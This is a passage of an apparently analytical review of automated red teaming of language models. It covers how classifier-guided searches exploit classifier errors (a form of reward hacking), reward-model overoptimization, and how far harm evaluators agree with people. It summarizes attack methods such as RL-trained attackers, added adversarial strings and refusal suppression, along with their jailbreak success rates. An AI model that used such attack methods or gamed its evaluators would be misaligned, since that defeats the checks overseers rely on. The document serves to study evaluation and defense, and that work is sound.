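The instructions may also have led contractors to label some surprising truths as false. Contractors were told to choose "false" if a statement sounded simply absurd, but several of the openings had asked GPT-3 for "weird", "crazy" or "unusual" facts. A good answer to such a request would be a true statement that sounds absurd.

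Two contractors labelled each statement. Their labels matched on 60.5% of statements, and on 11.7% one chose "true" and the other "false". The researchers counted a statement as true or false if both contractors chose that label, or if one did and the other chose "neither". They labelled direct conflicts "neither". The final labels were 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither.

Direct conflicts made up 11.7 of those 18 percentage points, so about two thirds of the "neither" class consists of statements that one contractor thought true and another thought false. Only about 6% of all statements seemed vague, subjective or obscure to both contractors, although the third label was meant to keep such statements from being forced into "true" or "false".

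The "false" class is also unreliable. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) later kept only the statements that both contractors had labeled true or both had labeled false, then removed true ones until the two groups were equal. This left 4,450 statements, which implies that both contractors had labeled about 2,225 false. That is roughly half of the 4,400 statements in CommonClaim's "false" class, so the other half depend on a single contractor's vote. Together, these figures imply a Cohen's kappa of about 0.3 between the two contractors.

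### What the falsehood classifier learned

The researchers trained five more RoBERTa classifiers on these labels. On validation statements, the classifiers correctly labeled an average of 90% of the true ones, 44% of the false ones and 19% of the "neither" ones. If the validation set had the same mix as the whole dataset, their overall accuracy was about 67%, compared with 60% for a program that labeled every statement true.

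The low figure for "neither" is unsurprising because that class contains sentences that two particular people disagreed about, and a sentence's wording need not show their disagreement.

Before the search, the classifiers labelled 30% of the sampled statements false, while the contractors had labelled only 22% false. Even if the classifiers had caught every statement the contractors labelled false, only 73% of their flags would have been correct.

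The true figure was probably lower. If the classifiers' 44% accuracy on false statements in the validation set held for the whole sample, the false statements they correctly identified made up about 9.7% of all statements (44% of 22%), and their precision was about 32%. This estimate may be pessimistic, because most of the sample was training data, and classifiers usually do better on statements they were trained on.

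On the same assumption, we can work out what the other flags were. The classifiers misjudged 10% of true statements and 81% of "neither" statements, and these errors make up about 20.6% of the sample. The classifiers could have flagged 30% of the sample only by calling nearly all of these misjudged statements false. Almost half of the flagged statements would then have come from the "neither" class, and about a fifth from the "true" class. A score from these classifiers would be better described as a sign that a statement is odd or disputed than as a sign that it is false.

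### Three sources of labels

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other sources of labels. For one of these, they gave the same 20,000 statements to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and asked it whether each was commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither.

The other source was *CREAK* (2021), a dataset with 5,779 true and 5,768 false statements available for training. *CREAK* describes its claims as easy for people to verify with common sense and a little knowledge of the subject. Casper and colleagues object that this description is based on how the dataset was made rather than on tests with people, and that typical adults wouldn't know many of the facts in it.

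The table compares the three versions. "Flagged" means that the classifiers used in that version labelled the text false.

| | Human labels (CommonClaim) | ChatGPT labels | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true statements | 90% | 87% | 78% |
| Accuracy on false statements | 44% | 63% | 75% |
| Accuracy on "neither" | 19% | 58% | No such label |
| Sampled statements flagged before the search | 30% | 17% | 61% |
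| Responses flagged after the search | 74% | 76% | 95% |
| Responses on inspection | Often garbled, sometimes political misinformation | Toxic or violent text, or strings of code-like words | Toxic or violent text |

Casper and colleagues saw no tendency towards falsehood in the responses from the ChatGPT and CREAK versions, even though the ChatGPT version did best by flagged share alone, with a more than fourfold rise. The searches had found text that the classifiers labelled false for some other reason. As a partial check, the researchers ran the printed examples from both versions through the classifier trained on human labels, which did not label them false.

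The red team concludes that human labels may be key to successful red teaming, and that labels from a chatbot or an outside dataset may not be good enough. The result with the CREAK classifier is weak evidence for this, because CREAK differs from CommonClaim in who wrote the statements, how they got their labels and how many label options there were. With no "neither" option, the classifier had to call nonsense either true or false. It also labelled 61% of GPT-3's statements false when people had called only 22% false, so it was unsuited to these texts before the search began.

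The ChatGPT version is a fairer comparison because only the labeller changed. ChatGPT matched the contractors' combined label on 54% of statements, a kappa of about 0.25. That is not much worse than the two contractors' agreement with each other, so general unreliability can't easily explain the difference in results.

ChatGPT differed from people on "false", the label that mattered most. Of the statements people had labelled false, it gave only about 27% the same label and called half "neither". Of the statements ChatGPT called false, people had labelled as many true as false. Casper and colleagues suggest that biased labels made the classifier easier to exploit, but they say the cause is unclear. They ran only two searches per version. The chatbot was also an early one that received a single short question per statement, so the result doesn't show that current models would fail at the same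 job.

### Did anyone check the responses?

In the toxicity experiment, the stand-in for the raters evaluated the final responses. The equivalent step in the falsehood experiment would have been to send the responses back to the contractors for labeling, but Casper and colleagues report no such labels. The 74% figure comes from the same classifiers that the search was trained to satisfy, and the researchers relied on their own reading when they described the responses as political misinformation.

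The contractors would have had to make 800 judgements to label 200 responses from the search and 200 ordinary statements, shuffled together, twice each. At ten seconds per judgement, that would have taken a little over two hours.

The printed examples suggest that the failure rate could be far below 74% by human judgment. Most of the ten responses in the human-label version break off mid-sentence or are too garbled to make a clear claim. The contractors' instructions classed incomplete and ungrammatical statements as "neither", so people following them would probably have given many of these responses that label.

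The classifiers also had little training on such text, because the researchers had removed sentences without a final full stop from the sample. The training data consisted mainly of complete, tidy statements, but during the search the classifiers had to score fragments that continued strange prompts. Their validation accuracy was low even though it was measured on much easier text.

### Is accuracy beside the point?

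Casper and colleagues say that a classifier used for red teaming needs to give the search a suitable reward signal, and that its accuracy isn't important. They have a point, because a search needs scores that tend to rise as responses get closer to real failures, and it can succeed despite many individual mistakes if somebody checks the results afterwards. In the toxicity experiment, an ensemble that missed about a quarter of toxic sentences still led to a large rise in toxicity, as measured by the stand-in for human judgment.

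The falsehood experiment supports part of the claim. The human-label classifiers were the least accurate on false statements, yet only the searches that used them produced responses with any tendency to be false. Validation accuracy evidently didn't predict how useful a classifier would be once a search optimized against it.

But this is also a reason for caution, because the red team can't know in advance whether its reward is suitable. The ChatGPT and CREAK classifiers had better validation figures but produced nothing useful. Only reading the responses revealed this problem, which is a form of reward hacking. Accuracy does matter when the same classifier is also used for the final count.

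The prompts' political subject matter is the hardest result to interpret. In both searches with human labels, the prompts were mainly about Republicans, Democrats, Russia and Barack Obama. The researchers looked through CommonClaim for the source of this pattern and found almost nothing. Among the statements labelled false, none mentioned Republicans or Congress, one mentioned Democrats, one said that Obama was the current president, and one was about Russia and politics.

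They infer that the classifiers, trained on trivia about animals and history, had generalised enough to detect that GPT-3's political text was often disinformation. This is possible, since political accusations may share features, such as exaggeration, with the statements people called false.

The results could also mean that the classifiers treated any sentence about one party accusing another as false, even when it was true. The training data contained almost no political statements, so the classifiers would have had little chance to learn to give true ones a low score. The search would have found this error as easily as it found real falsehoods. A search without the diversity reward also produced political prompts, and 61 of 100 were identical, so the preference for politics was not an accident of one run, but this doesn't show whether the responses were false. A simple test would be to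 give the classifiers ordinary true sentences about the two parties and count how many they flagged, but the researchers report no such test.

### Does this answer the filtering objection?

Casper and colleagues object that an existing classifier could simply serve as a filter, so they make building the classifier part of red teaming. A team that starts from scratch ends up with a labelled dataset, a classifier and prompts that cause failures. The developer can then use the classifier as a filter, study the labelled examples to see how the model represents failures, and train the model on those prompts.

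This is a convincing defence of sampling a model's outputs and having people label them, since no filter can exist until somebody has done that work, but it is a less convincing defence of the search. Once the team has its classifier, the developer can filter with it, so the original objection applies again to every failure the search finds with that classifier.

The search is therefore worthwhile only if the prompts it finds are useful. Casper and colleagues suggest uses for them but don't test any. They also call their approach competitive with filtering, although none of their experiments compares the two. In the toxicity experiment, a suitable classifier existed from the start, so a developer could have used it as the filter.

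Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) argue in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that filtering outputs is usually impractical because the model may have to write several responses before one passes, and sometimes none will. They think it is better to find the failures before release and train the model to avoid them.

The extra computation depends on how often the filter rejects a response. If it rejects a share f and the attempts are independent, the model needs 1/(1 − f) attempts on average. At a 1% rejection rate, the extra computation is negligible. At 74%, the model needs nearly four attempts, but only prompts like those from the search would cause so many rejections, and the developer could answer them with a refusal instead. Training on the discovered prompts might also improve the model itself, which is the better part of the argument.

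### What later researchers did with CommonClaim and the method

CommonClaim has been used for longer as a test of truth than as a tool for red teaming. Marks and Tegmark used 4,450 of its statements to test probes of models' internal activity. They grouped it with datasets whose statements are sometimes ambiguous, malformed or controversial. One of their examples is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is labeled true but depends on whether the speaker is a botanist or a cook.

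Keeping only unanimous labels removes many doubtful cases, but it can't remove a misconception that both contractors shared. A probe that correctly detected that a model knows camels' humps contain fat would be marked wrong on the statement about humps, if that statement was selected. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a similar limit in their main experiments, which used simple, uncontroversial statements and so couldn't separate what is true from what people commonly believe.

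Other studies then used their version. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) and *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) both use it and mention that the labels reflect common knowledge. *Latent Debate* (2025) uses a balanced set of 500 statements from it and describes them as a test of whether a model can correctly judge truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) says that CommonClaim contains many questions designed to trick models with misconceptions. That describes TruthfulQA, but CommonClaim consists of statements that GPT-3 wrote when asked for facts.

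Other work supports the idea of a third label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined 1,749 items from fact-checking datasets and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. Correcting the errors and setting aside the ambiguous items changed the ranking of some models. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also sorts statements into true, false and neither, but it uses "neither" for statements whose answer the model can't have learned. Its examples are about invented places, such as the city of Staakess. Combining the two datasets would therefore mix statements that people disagree about with statements that nobody could know anything about.

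Later work on automated red teaming has focused on the diversity reward. Hong and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline when attacking a small GPT-2 model. The baseline produced about as many toxic responses as their own method, but its prompts were much less varied. They explain that rewarding varied responses doesn't stop the generator from returning to prompts it has already tried. Their method rewards new prompts for differing from all earlier ones in wording and meaning.

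The baseline may not be an exact copy. Hong and colleagues describe it as rewarding differences between the target's responses, while Casper and colleagues describe a reward for differences between prompts. The criticism still applies, because the original reward compared prompts only within a batch, so a generator could earn it by producing the same varied set in every batch.

Casper and colleagues admitted that their prompts still fell into a few patterns, and the problem has persisted in later work. *Active Attacks* reports that even searches designed for diversity often settle on a few kinds of prompt once these earn a high reward. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate.

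In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI credit Casper and colleagues with making the classifier's training part of the process, but they avoid that step. Instead, a language model writes many specific goals, each with its own criterion, such as whether a response explains in detail how to embezzle money. A prompted judge answers yes or no, and its probability of "yes" becomes the reward. For unsafe content, the researchers average this probability with the score from OpenAI's moderation service.

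This makes it easy to search for many kinds of failure at once, including ones for which no general classifier could exist, such as a chatbot obeying an instruction hidden in a document. It also removes the need to sample the target's own outputs and have people read them. But the criteria can cover only failures that a person or a language model came up with beforehand, and the purpose of starting from scratch was to discover the others.

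## What goes wrong when a classifier also guides the search for failures?

A classifier's error rates describe its performance on texts chosen without looking at its scores. An automated search keeps texts that score highly and looks for more like them. These include real failures, but also harmless texts that the classifier misjudges, and the score alone can't separate the two. This is how the search against the CREAK classifier could get 95% of its responses flagged even though they did not tend to be false.

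### How a search collects mistakes

The simplest search makes the same request many times and keeps the highest-scoring reply. Suppose that a model never writes anything harmful and that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 replies is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, a red team that allows 100 attempts per goal would report an attack success rate of about 63% against a perfectly safe model. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05% to bring that figure below 5%. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would require running the classifier on nearly 6,000 harmless texts without a single false flag.

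Classifiers tend to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of text. Suppose a classifier flags every harmless mention of one subject, which comes up in 1% of replies. Its average false positive rate is 1%, but a search that learns to bring up the subject can increase the flagged share from 1% to 100% without finding a real failure.

A search guided by a classifier may find real failures or harmless replies that the classifier flags by mistake, depending on which are easier to reach. If a model rarely fails, most of the replies that the classifier flags may be harmless. Reinforcement learning builds on whatever earns a reward early, so a search against a safer model is more likely to end up exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

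### An early search and its checks

Perez and colleagues used the same classifier to guide their search for failures and to count the failures they found. They fine-tuned it on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which contains conversations where paid workers tried to provoke chatbots, along with human labels of which remarks were offensive. The classifier was right 84.5% of the time on test conversations from the same dataset.

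A language model that had not been trained for the task wrote half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. If it wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless replies, it could have produced this count even if none of the replies were offensive. Many of the flags were clearly right, since the published replies include insults, threats and a joke about dyslexic people. But the researchers don't report having people check what share of the 18,444 were offensive.

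The researchers did find and correct one bias in the classifier. It flagged the red team's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In the training conversations, the human provocateur always spoke first, so remarks in odd-numbered positions were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, and the classifier had learned to associate those positions with offensiveness. The researchers put "Hello" before each question to move it to an even-numbered position, and the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5. They corrected the scores for questions but not the count of offensive replies.

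The researchers then trained the question writer by reinforcement learning. If r is the classifier's probability that a reply is offensive, the reward was −ln(1 − r). A reply that scored 0.9 earned 2.3, and one that scored 0.99 earned 4.6, so training strongly favoured the most extreme scores. A penalty limited this by reducing the reward as the question writer moved away from its original behaviour. The table shows the results as the researchers weakened the penalty.

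| How the questions were written | Replies flagged | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Training with penalty weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Training with penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Training with penalty weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 23.3% |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The chatbot may well have answered such questions offensively. In one printed reply, it chooses invisibility as a superpower because it is useful for spying on people. But readers could disagree about whether that is offensive, and the search would have found the same word if the classifier was too strict about such answers. Human labels for 100 of the replies would have helped a lot in determining whether the replies were offensive or the classifier was too strict.

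### What does agreement between classifiers prove?

Hong and colleagues recognised that their search might overfit to its classifier, a RoBERTa model trained to detect hate speech. They tested for this with responses from Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The RoBERTa scores correlated at 0.95 with those of a Detoxify classifier and at 0.92 with those of a classifier trained on ToxiGen. They also asked GPT-4 to label 3,000 responses from each search method as toxic or not.

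They conclude from the correlations that the search did not overfit to a single classifier, and describe precision and recall against GPT-4's labels as near one. They report a recall of 0.94 but a precision of only 0.71, and their table of matches and mismatches implies a precision of just 0.53. By these figures, GPT-4 rejected between 29% and 47% of the responses that RoBERTa flagged. In the table, RoBERTa called 44.5% of responses toxic and GPT-4 called 27.2% toxic.

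This gap is more surprising because GPT-4's instructions defined toxic text broadly, to include anything impolite, sexual, scary or likely to make anyone uncomfortable. One would expect GPT-4 to flag more responses than a hate speech classifier, not fewer. But GPT-4 also makes mistakes, and only human labels could show which of the two was closer to people's judgements.

The correlations and the GPT-4 comparison come from the same experiment, which shows that three toxicity classifiers can agree closely on responses even when a different kind of evaluator rejects many of the flags. Two classifiers can learn the same mistakes if they train on the same comments, or on comments that people labelled under similar instructions. Suppose a search produces 100 false flags. A second classifier with independent errors and a false positive rate of 1% would confirm about one of them, but a classifier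 that shared half of the first one's errors would confirm 50. Hong and colleagues don't say how much their classifiers' training data overlapped.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured such an overlap for Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. The guard model Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of those 30, and another, WildGuard, missed 16. If their errors were independent, Jev and Llama Guard 3 would have shared about three misses. Separately developed evaluators can therefore have much the same weaknesses, though these errors were misses, not false alarms.

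Hong and colleagues also attacked a chat version of LLaMA 2 that its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies. Using the ToxiGen classifier, they report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses. Most of the responses they print are confused refusals. One says that cats cannot be friends with humans because cats lack the emotional intelligence, and it scored 0.99. Another says that college football is not "a real or possible activity" and scored 0.51. ToxiGen contains many statements that belittle groups of people, so the classifier may have reacted to sentences about what cats or children cannot do.

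The searches in this part of the study generated about 40,000 prompts each. If this one did too, the 196 successes are about 0.5% of its prompts, and a false positive rate of 0.5% could explain all of them.

The researchers and their colleagues, 16 people in all, also attacked the same model for five minutes each. None of their 100 prompts drew a response that scored above 0.5, and the researchers took this as evidence that automated red teaming is strong. But if each human prompt had the same 0.5% chance of drawing such a response as the automated ones, all 100 would fail about 61% of the time. The people were also looking for replies that they considered toxic, while in the automated search any reply with a high score counted as a success.

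### When more searching makes the result worse

The same problem affects any system that optimises a learned score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of answers. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

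At first both scores rose. With further optimisation the proxy score kept rising, but the gold reward levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with these formulas:

Picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward, and d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the model's original ones. Specifically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α reflects how fast the gold reward improves at the start, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. When one picks the best of n answers, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β.

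The value d measures the pressure from choosing the best of n answers, where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. It is about 1.9 for the best of 100 answers and only about 3.2 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger d, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

Selection explains part of the effect. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus random noise, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average can then be expected to have a gold reward only about 1 point above average, because noise accounts for the other point. Such noise makes high proxy scores overestimate the gold reward, but the gold reward still rises with the proxy score. Because the gold reward fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have been of a different kind or that another process also contributed.

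Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise argues that when the true reward starts to fall depends on how many comparisons the proxy was trained on. A red team with a few hundred labelled failures would therefore probably reach that point early.

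These results apply only indirectly to red teaming. Gao and colleagues rewarded the model that wrote the answers. A red-team model writes prompts instead, and the classifier usually scores the target's response, so the search can exploit only the classifier's errors on text the target can be made to write. The gold reward in the experiments also came from a model rather than from human raters.

### Separate the search from the count

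The most common safeguard is to guide the search with one evaluator and count successes with another. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to hold conversations of up to five turns. A small guard model supplied the reward, and an attack counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave the response the highest of five harmfulness ratings. The attacker trained against only one small model and was tested on 12 others, where its attacks succeeded 81.5% of the time on average.

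Attacks that only exploited the guard model's quirks would probably have failed this test, but the test can't rule out errors that the two evaluators share. Three people also rated 30 of the conversations, and the kappa between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.747. At the reported success rate, about 24 of those 30 would be successes. Even if the raters had confirmed all 24, up to about 12% of all reported successes could still have been false.

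Lee and colleagues also kept two reference judges out of the reward. They were training models to refuse harmful requests, and the models might have learned instead to write harmful replies that the reward judge, Jev, missed. When the reward was Jev's probability, harmful replies that Jev confidently passed became rarer in all 11 runs, according to the main reference judge. When the researchers reduced the reward to pass or fail, such replies became more common in both runs. Detecting this difference required a separate judge, because Jev passed these replies.

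The choice of separate judge also matters. Lee and colleagues recommend using a second reference judge because a judge that resembles the reward judge can miss the same failures. When WildGuard supplied the reward, the second reference judge detected a rise in missed harm in one of two runs.

Some red teams can avoid learned scores for part of their work. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models. In some tasks, a program checks whether the attack succeeded, for example by testing whether the target revealed a secret PIN. No such test exists for harmful requests, so the reward comes from a written scoring guide. For these requests, the researchers reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the target to do something like translate it, because the answer would score as harmful without telling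 the user anything new.

### Have people read what the search found

Having people check flagged responses takes little effort compared with running a search. If they read 100 randomly chosen flagged responses and confirm 71, the true precision is probably between 61% and 79%. They should also read the highest-scoring responses, since the search is learning to produce responses like those. Comparing samples from early and late in the search would show whether precision is falling.

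Reading individual attacks also reveals problems that an aggregate figure doesn't show. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a search that earned high scores through repetition, without providing real evidence about the defence under test. The paper advises red teams to watch how attacks behave and not to rely on a single metric. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on human-written attacks, the automatic grading reported one successful attack. A person inspected it and found a grading error, so the model's entire reported failure rate on the test came from that one mistake.

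### Retrain the classifier on the search's results

A red team can label the outputs its search found, add them to the classifier's training data and run the search again. In principle, this corrects the mistakes that the search exploited. Gao and colleagues found that more data helps, but they added ordinary comparisons, not examples from an earlier search, so their result is only indirect support.

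Human labels collected before a search may not be enough to check the classifier that guides it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an AI system's instructions to raise a prompted judge's score. The program learned to pack explanations with keywords that the judge scored highly. The researchers had tuned the judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a small set of cases, but it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

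After retraining, as after one of Perspective's updates, the team has to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

### Ensembles and diversity rewards

To fool an ensemble, a search must find text that misleads most of its classifiers, which is hardest when their errors differ. Casper and colleagues trained all five classifiers in each ensemble on the same labels, and two of their three falsehood ensembles still rewarded text with no tendency to be false. Adding other kinds of evaluators may not help enough either. Lee and colleagues gave general language models, including some of the most capable, ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and no model caught more than one.

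Diversity rewards stop a search from repeating one successful prompt, so a single classifier error is less likely to dominate the results. But they can lead the search to many different errors. When Hong and colleagues rewarded novelty in their attack on LLaMA 2, the prompts ranged from cats to college football, but many drew the same kind of harmless refusal.

Wallace and colleagues got more varied attacks by training against many target models. With a single target, their attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained it against nine, it found attacks that worked on one model and often failed on the others, which suggests it was exploiting weaknesses in particular models. An attack that worked only by exploiting errors in a shared grader would be more likely to succeed against all nine.

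## How far do classifiers agree with people on the outputs of red teaming?

Two studies from 2026 found very different levels of agreement between people and the HarmBench classifier, a language model with 13 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to decide whether a response carries out a given harmful request. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March, found that the classifier agreed with people on as few as 45% of responses, when tossing a coin would give 50%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reported error counts that correspond to 97% agreement. Both results can be right, because the two teams had people label different kinds of responses.

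### Near chance on responses already flagged

For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers used several methods to attack four language models with harmful requests. One method made as many as 10,000 attempts per request, too many for people to read, and most attempts failed. The researchers therefore used StrongREJECT, another fine-tuned evaluator, to score each response for harm from 0 to 1. People labelled only the responses that scored above 0.5.

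The researchers labelled 2,370 of these responses, and paid annotators who had passed a ten-example quiz labelled the other 4,272. Both groups used a five-point scale, where 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them.

People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) as harmful. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful, but this must be a mistake, because it also reports that ratings become rarer towards the harmful end of the scale. By the human labels, almost four in five of the responses StrongREJECT flagged were false positives.

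The researchers then tested four evaluators on 2,746 of the labelled responses, chosen so that half were harmful for each combination of attack and target model. The evaluators' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. Changing the threshold didn't help much. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, one evaluator's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where random scores would get 0.5.

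The researchers blame three kinds of distribution shift, which also interact. An attack can make a model write strange text, writing style varies between target models, and some topics are harder to judge than others. When the researchers sent requests without any attack, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Average accuracy rose to 70% when they kept only the 41 requests whose responses the evaluators judged most accurately. They published these requests as a more reliable benchmark, though a red team using it will learn less about harms that are hard to recognise.

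Errors of this size can change which attack looks most successful. On one small model, the attack that made thousands of attempts had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers adjusted each attack's rate for its false alarms.

They also found that people did not judge responses to be more harmful as attacks continued to optimise their prompts. This may be partly because people labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, which excluded most refusals. An attack that got better at overcoming refusals would therefore show no progress among the responses that were labelled.

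### Nearly perfect on all responses

Wan and colleagues first reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 66 report an attack success rate, but only five define harmfulness in their own terms and 23 give no definition. Most of the others borrow a definition from earlier work or leave it to the evaluator. Classifiers are used in 39 of the 76 papers (51.3%), prompted judges in 35 (46.1%), lists of refusal phrases in 14 (18.4%) and human annotation in 13 (17.1%), often in combination.

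The researchers then gave the same outputs to eight evaluators that these papers had used. The outputs came from two small chat models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were each given 520 harmful requests under two attacks. One attack adds a computed string of characters to the request, and the other alters the model's internal activity to suppress refusals. The first author read all 1,040 responses to the added-string attack and counted 48 successes, 22 from Llama 2 and 26 from Llama 3. The table compares the evaluators with those labels. The accuracy column follows from the two error columns.

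| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 96.7% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 0.21 |
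| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 96.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 97.9% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 97.0% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 98.4% | 0.81 |
| A program that never flags anything | 0% | 0% | 48 | 0 | 95.4% | 0 |

Accuracy is a poor guide because 95% of the responses were failed attacks. OpenAI's service was less accurate than a program that never flags anything. The HarmBench classifier was right 97.4% of the time but missed 21 of the 48 successful attacks. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, distinguishes the evaluators much better, with scores ranging from 0.21 to 0.81.

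Wan and colleagues also tried a RoBERTa classifier trained to detect toxicity. It flagged three of the 1,040 responses and missed all 48 successes, yet its accuracy, by the same calculation, was 95.1%. A model can explain how to commit a crime in polite language, so a toxicity classifier is the wrong tool for this kind of red teaming.

The choice of evaluator also affected which model looked safer. The human labels show hardly any difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3. According to the HarmBench classifier, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Llama 3, while OpenAI's service gave the opposite result. The evidence for this reversal is limited. Only the difference found by OpenAI's service remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and the other six evaluators put the two models within one percentage point of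 each other.

All eight evaluators gave suppressing refusals a far higher success rate than adding a string, but the rate for suppressing refusals ranged from 66% to 97%. An evaluator can therefore detect a very large difference between attacks and still be unable to rank two models with similar failure rates.

Even with the same judge, the results depended on the threshold for success. With a threshold of 3 out of 5, the first GPT-4o judge gave a success rate of 4.6%. When only the maximum score counted, as in some papers, the rate was 1.3% and kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.31. The threshold mattered much less for the judge that used a scale of 0 to 10, because it gave most responses a score near 0 or 10.

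### How selection turns high accuracy into chance

Most of the 1,040 responses in the November study were easy to judge. All eight evaluators rejected 918 of them, so any evaluator that could recognise an ordinary refusal would look accurate. The evaluators disagreed about 112 responses, including 39 of the 48 successes. The published error counts imply that seven of the evaluators were right on roughly 70% to 90% of those 112 responses, while OpenAI's service was right on about a third.

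Removing easy cases therefore lowers accuracy considerably, but doesn't usually reduce it to chance. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) provides further evidence from two datasets, one of which contains 330 responses with all refusals removed. People had labelled 73 of these as successes. The best of six evaluators was right on 95.2% of the responses and one of the weakest on 85.5%, compared with 78% for a program that never flagged anything.

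The March study went further than removing refusals and kept only the responses that another evaluator, StrongREJECT, had flagged. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless response in the sample. An evaluator that tends to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT will do badly on such a sample, even if it is accurate on responses in general.

Suppose a red team collects 10,000 responses, of which 300 are harmful. The first evaluator flags 240 of the harmful responses and 800 of the harmless ones. The second evaluator flags the same number of each, including 90% of the harmful responses and 80% of the harmless responses that the first one flagged. The table shows the second evaluator's accuracy on three samples of these responses.

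| | All responses | Flagged by the first evaluator | Flagged, with equal numbers of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Harmless responses | 9,700 | 800 | 240 |
| Harmful responses correctly flagged | 240 | 216 | 216 |
| Harmless responses correctly passed | 8,900 | 160 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 36% | 55% |

The second evaluator's accuracy falls from 91% to 55%, even though the evaluator and the responses are unchanged. An exact copy of the first evaluator would score 50% on the last sample, however accurate it was overall. If the two evaluators made errors independently, the second would be right on about 86% of that sample, so the fall to near chance is due to both selection and shared errors.

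Selection also affects the AUC. StrongREJECT had removed most of the obviously harmless responses, which are the easiest for an evaluator to rank below the harmful ones.

This makes it hard to tell how much of the March result comes from distribution shift. To find out, the researchers would have needed to put ordinary responses through the same filter and see whether the evaluators did better on those. The differences between attacks and between models are some evidence of a shift, but the filter may also have worked better on some attacks and models than on others.

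The result is still a problem for red teams, because they count flagged responses as successes and may want a second evaluator to confirm them.

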